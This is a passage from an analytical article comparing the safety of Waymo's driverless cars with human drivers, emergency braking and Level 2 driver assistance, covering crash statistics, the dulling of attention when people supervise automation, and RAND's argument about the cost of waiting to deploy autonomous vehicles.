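A fairer method is to count every fatal crash that involved a Waymo, whoever was at fault. There were two by the end of June 2026, in San Francisco and Tempe, and the Dallas crash came in August. The IIHS researchers counted 4,895 human drivers in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. That is twice the national death rate, partly because a crash between two cars counts once for each driver. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by the end of June.

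Two is well below the six expected of human drivers, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time by chance. If the Dallas crash had happened six weeks earlier, the count would have been three, and the chance of a count that low would have been about 15%.

Conclusions based on so few crashes can quickly reverse. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that two fatal crashes in 127 million miles gave Waymo a worse death rate than average American drivers, who cover around 80 million miles per death. Nine months later, Waymo's mileage had more than doubled without another fatal crash, so the same calculation now gives one fatal crash per 136 million miles, which is better than average.

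Koopman estimates that a clear comparison will take around 2 billion miles. Waymo had driven just over 220 million miles by the end of March (Waymo, 2026) and added about 50 million in the next three months. At that pace, reaching 2 billion would take more than eight years, though a growing fleet would get there sooner.

Until then, serious injuries are the best guide. Waymo's cars are probably less deadly than human drivers on city streets, because they are involved in about a twentieth as many serious crashes. They could still kill as many people, since two of the three serious crashes were fatal, but that would be surprising. The Waymo was not to blame in either fatal crash.

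### Emergency braking and partial automation

Automatic emergency braking acts only when a crash is close, so the driver has no reason to stop paying attention. According to Waymo's summary of the research, it prevents about half of rear-end crashes, which make up about a quarter of all crashes. That would prevent about one crash in eight. The effect on deaths is probably smaller, because rear-end crashes are less often fatal than head-on crashes or those involving pedestrians.

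The safety benefit of Level 2 is disputed. Girling reports that some safety analysts believe Level 2 has none. In 2024, IIHS and an affiliated institute that analyses insurance claims studied Nissan and BMW models and found little evidence that partial automation prevented crashes beyond those that other safety features already prevented.

Carmakers' comparisons can make Level 2 look better than it is. Cars with Level 2 normally also have emergency braking, so a simple comparison with older cars counts the benefit of emergency braking as a benefit of Level 2. Drivers also use Level 2 mostly on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. To correct for this, researchers would need to know how far people drive on each kind of road with Level 2 on, and American carmakers don't have to report that.

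Girling also cites IIHS ratings from March 2024 in which only 7% of the partial automation systems tested were "acceptable". The ratings assessed safeguards against misuse, such as driver monitoring. They suggest most carmakers had done too little to keep drivers attentive, but they don't show that the systems made crashes more common, because they didn't measure how often the cars crashed.

The table estimates crashes with injuries over 100 million miles on the city streets where Waymo operates.

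| Who drives | Crashes with injuries | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| An average human | 377 | Waymo's benchmark |
| A human with emergency braking | About 330 | One crash in eight prevented |
| A human with emergency braking and Level 2 | Unknown | No agreed effect for Level 2 |
| A driverless Waymo | 67 | Waymo's reports |

The second row is a rough estimate because it assumes that emergency braking reduces injury crashes as much as other crashes, and that the average car in the first row lacks it, although many cars already have it. But Level 2 would have to prevent about four-fifths of the remaining injury crashes to match Waymo's reported record, and no known study has found an effect nearly that large.

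### How supervising a car dulls attention

In principle, a human and a computer should make a good team because each can catch the other's mistakes, but people are bad at watching for something that rarely happens. In a 1948 experiment, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report occasional double jumps. They missed about a sixth of the jumps in the first half-hour and about a quarter after that.

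Drivers can also become less careful over weeks. In 2020, IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that volunteers who drove a Volvo with a Level 2 system for a month were more than twice as likely at the end as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. Only about ten people drove the Volvo, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Uber had a similar problem with its safety drivers in Arizona.

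This creates a problem for carmakers, because better software can make drivers less attentive. Suppose a system makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and an attentive driver catches 99% of them. One mistake then gets through every million miles. An update cuts the software's dangerous mistakes to one every 100,000 miles, but the driver, who now almost never has to step in, relaxes and catches only 90%. One mistake still gets through every million miles, so the car is no safer despite the tenfold improvement in its software.

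The real numbers are unknown and would vary between systems. A camera that tracks the driver's eyes could help drivers keep catching a high share of mistakes, though it can't detect whether someone looking at the road is thinking about it. Level 4 systems avoid this problem because they don't rely on a human in the car, but nobody inside is ready to brake when the software makes a mistake.

### RAND's argument against waiting

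If a crash slows down driverless cars, the delay could itself lead to deaths. RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017) made the best-known version of this argument. RAND researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves compared a policy of allowing driverless cars once they were 10% safer than the average human driver with one of waiting until they were 75% or 90% safer. According to RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles*, they modelled 500 scenarios with different introduction dates, adoption rates and speeds of improvement.

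Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that delaying autonomous vehicles never reduced deaths in the long run under any conditions tested, and under some it led to more than half a million additional deaths. Early introduction also saved more lives over 15 years under nearly all conditions. The cars save a few lives at first because they are slightly better than human drivers, and many more later because putting them on the road sooner lets them improve sooner.

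The argument depends on people accepting cars that are only slightly safer, and Shariff and colleagues found that few Americans would ride in one. It also depends on governments letting the cars stay on the road while they improve. A large fleet that was 10% safer than human drivers would still kill many people, and each death could lead to a suspension or stall a law. A premature launch might then delay the safer cars meant to follow.

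A rough calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose that the early cars cover 1% of American mileage. Human drivers would be involved in about 366 deaths over that distance in a year, so a 10% improvement would save 37 lives. Now suppose that mature driverless cars eventually cover half of all mileage and are 80% safer:

36,640 deaths × 0.5 × 0.8 ≈ 14,700 lives saved a year

An early launch would save about 14,700 lives if it brought that future one year closer, but about as many would be lost if a backlash postponed that future by a year. Either effect would be far larger than the 37 lives saved directly, so whether an early launch saves lives depends mainly on whether it speeds up or delays the technology.

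The American record partly supports both sides. The Uber crash helped stall a national law, but neither it nor the Cruise crash stopped Waymo from growing. So far, backlash has delayed careless companies more than the technology, though a death caused by a driverless car could have a different effect.

There is also an ethical objection, which the security expert Bruce Schneier calls compelling in *AI vs. Human Drivers*. The objection is that a company testing a cancer drug could not excuse harm to patients by pointing out that people would die of cancer anyway. Pedestrians have even less say than those patients, because nobody asks them to consent to a test.

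Waymo's reported 82% reduction in injuries already exceeds the lower threshold of the stricter of RAND's two policies. The argument about launching early now matters more for companies with short or secret records.

### How many lives depend on the choice today

Very few lives currently depend on whether Americans ride in robotaxis. At its spring 2026 pace, Waymo drives about 200 million miles a year, a distance over which average traffic would cause about two deaths. Even if Waymo's cars prevented all of those deaths, closing the service and returning its passengers to ordinary cars would add only about two deaths a year. A change in driver assistance that reduced American road deaths by 1% would save more than 360 lives a year.

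A shift to Level 2 would not necessarily save those people. The feature with the clearest benefit, emergency braking, is already in more than 90% of new cars, and buyers who pay for Super Cruise or Full Self-Driving mostly get steering and speed control. In the short run, a shift from robotaxis to Level 2 would probably change the number of deaths very little. The larger risk is that carmakers would spend less on full automation, delaying safer driverless cars by years.

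More driverless cars could also mean more driving. Zipper calculates that if they were 20% safer than human drivers but increased total driving by 30%, crashes would rise by 4%, because 0.8 × 1.3 = 1.04. Waymo's reported record of 82% fewer injury crashes per mile makes such a rise much less likely, since its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every human-driven mile they replaced before injury crashes rose. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a subway ride adds risk, since public transport is much safer than any car.

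Zipper would rather governments focus on measures such as protected bike lanes, speed cameras and smaller vehicles. He also favours intelligent speed assistance, a form of driver assistance that limits a driver's ability to exceed the speed limit. The human still drives, rather than passively supervising the system. It might have prevented the fatal crash that a speeding human driver caused in San Francisco in January 2025.
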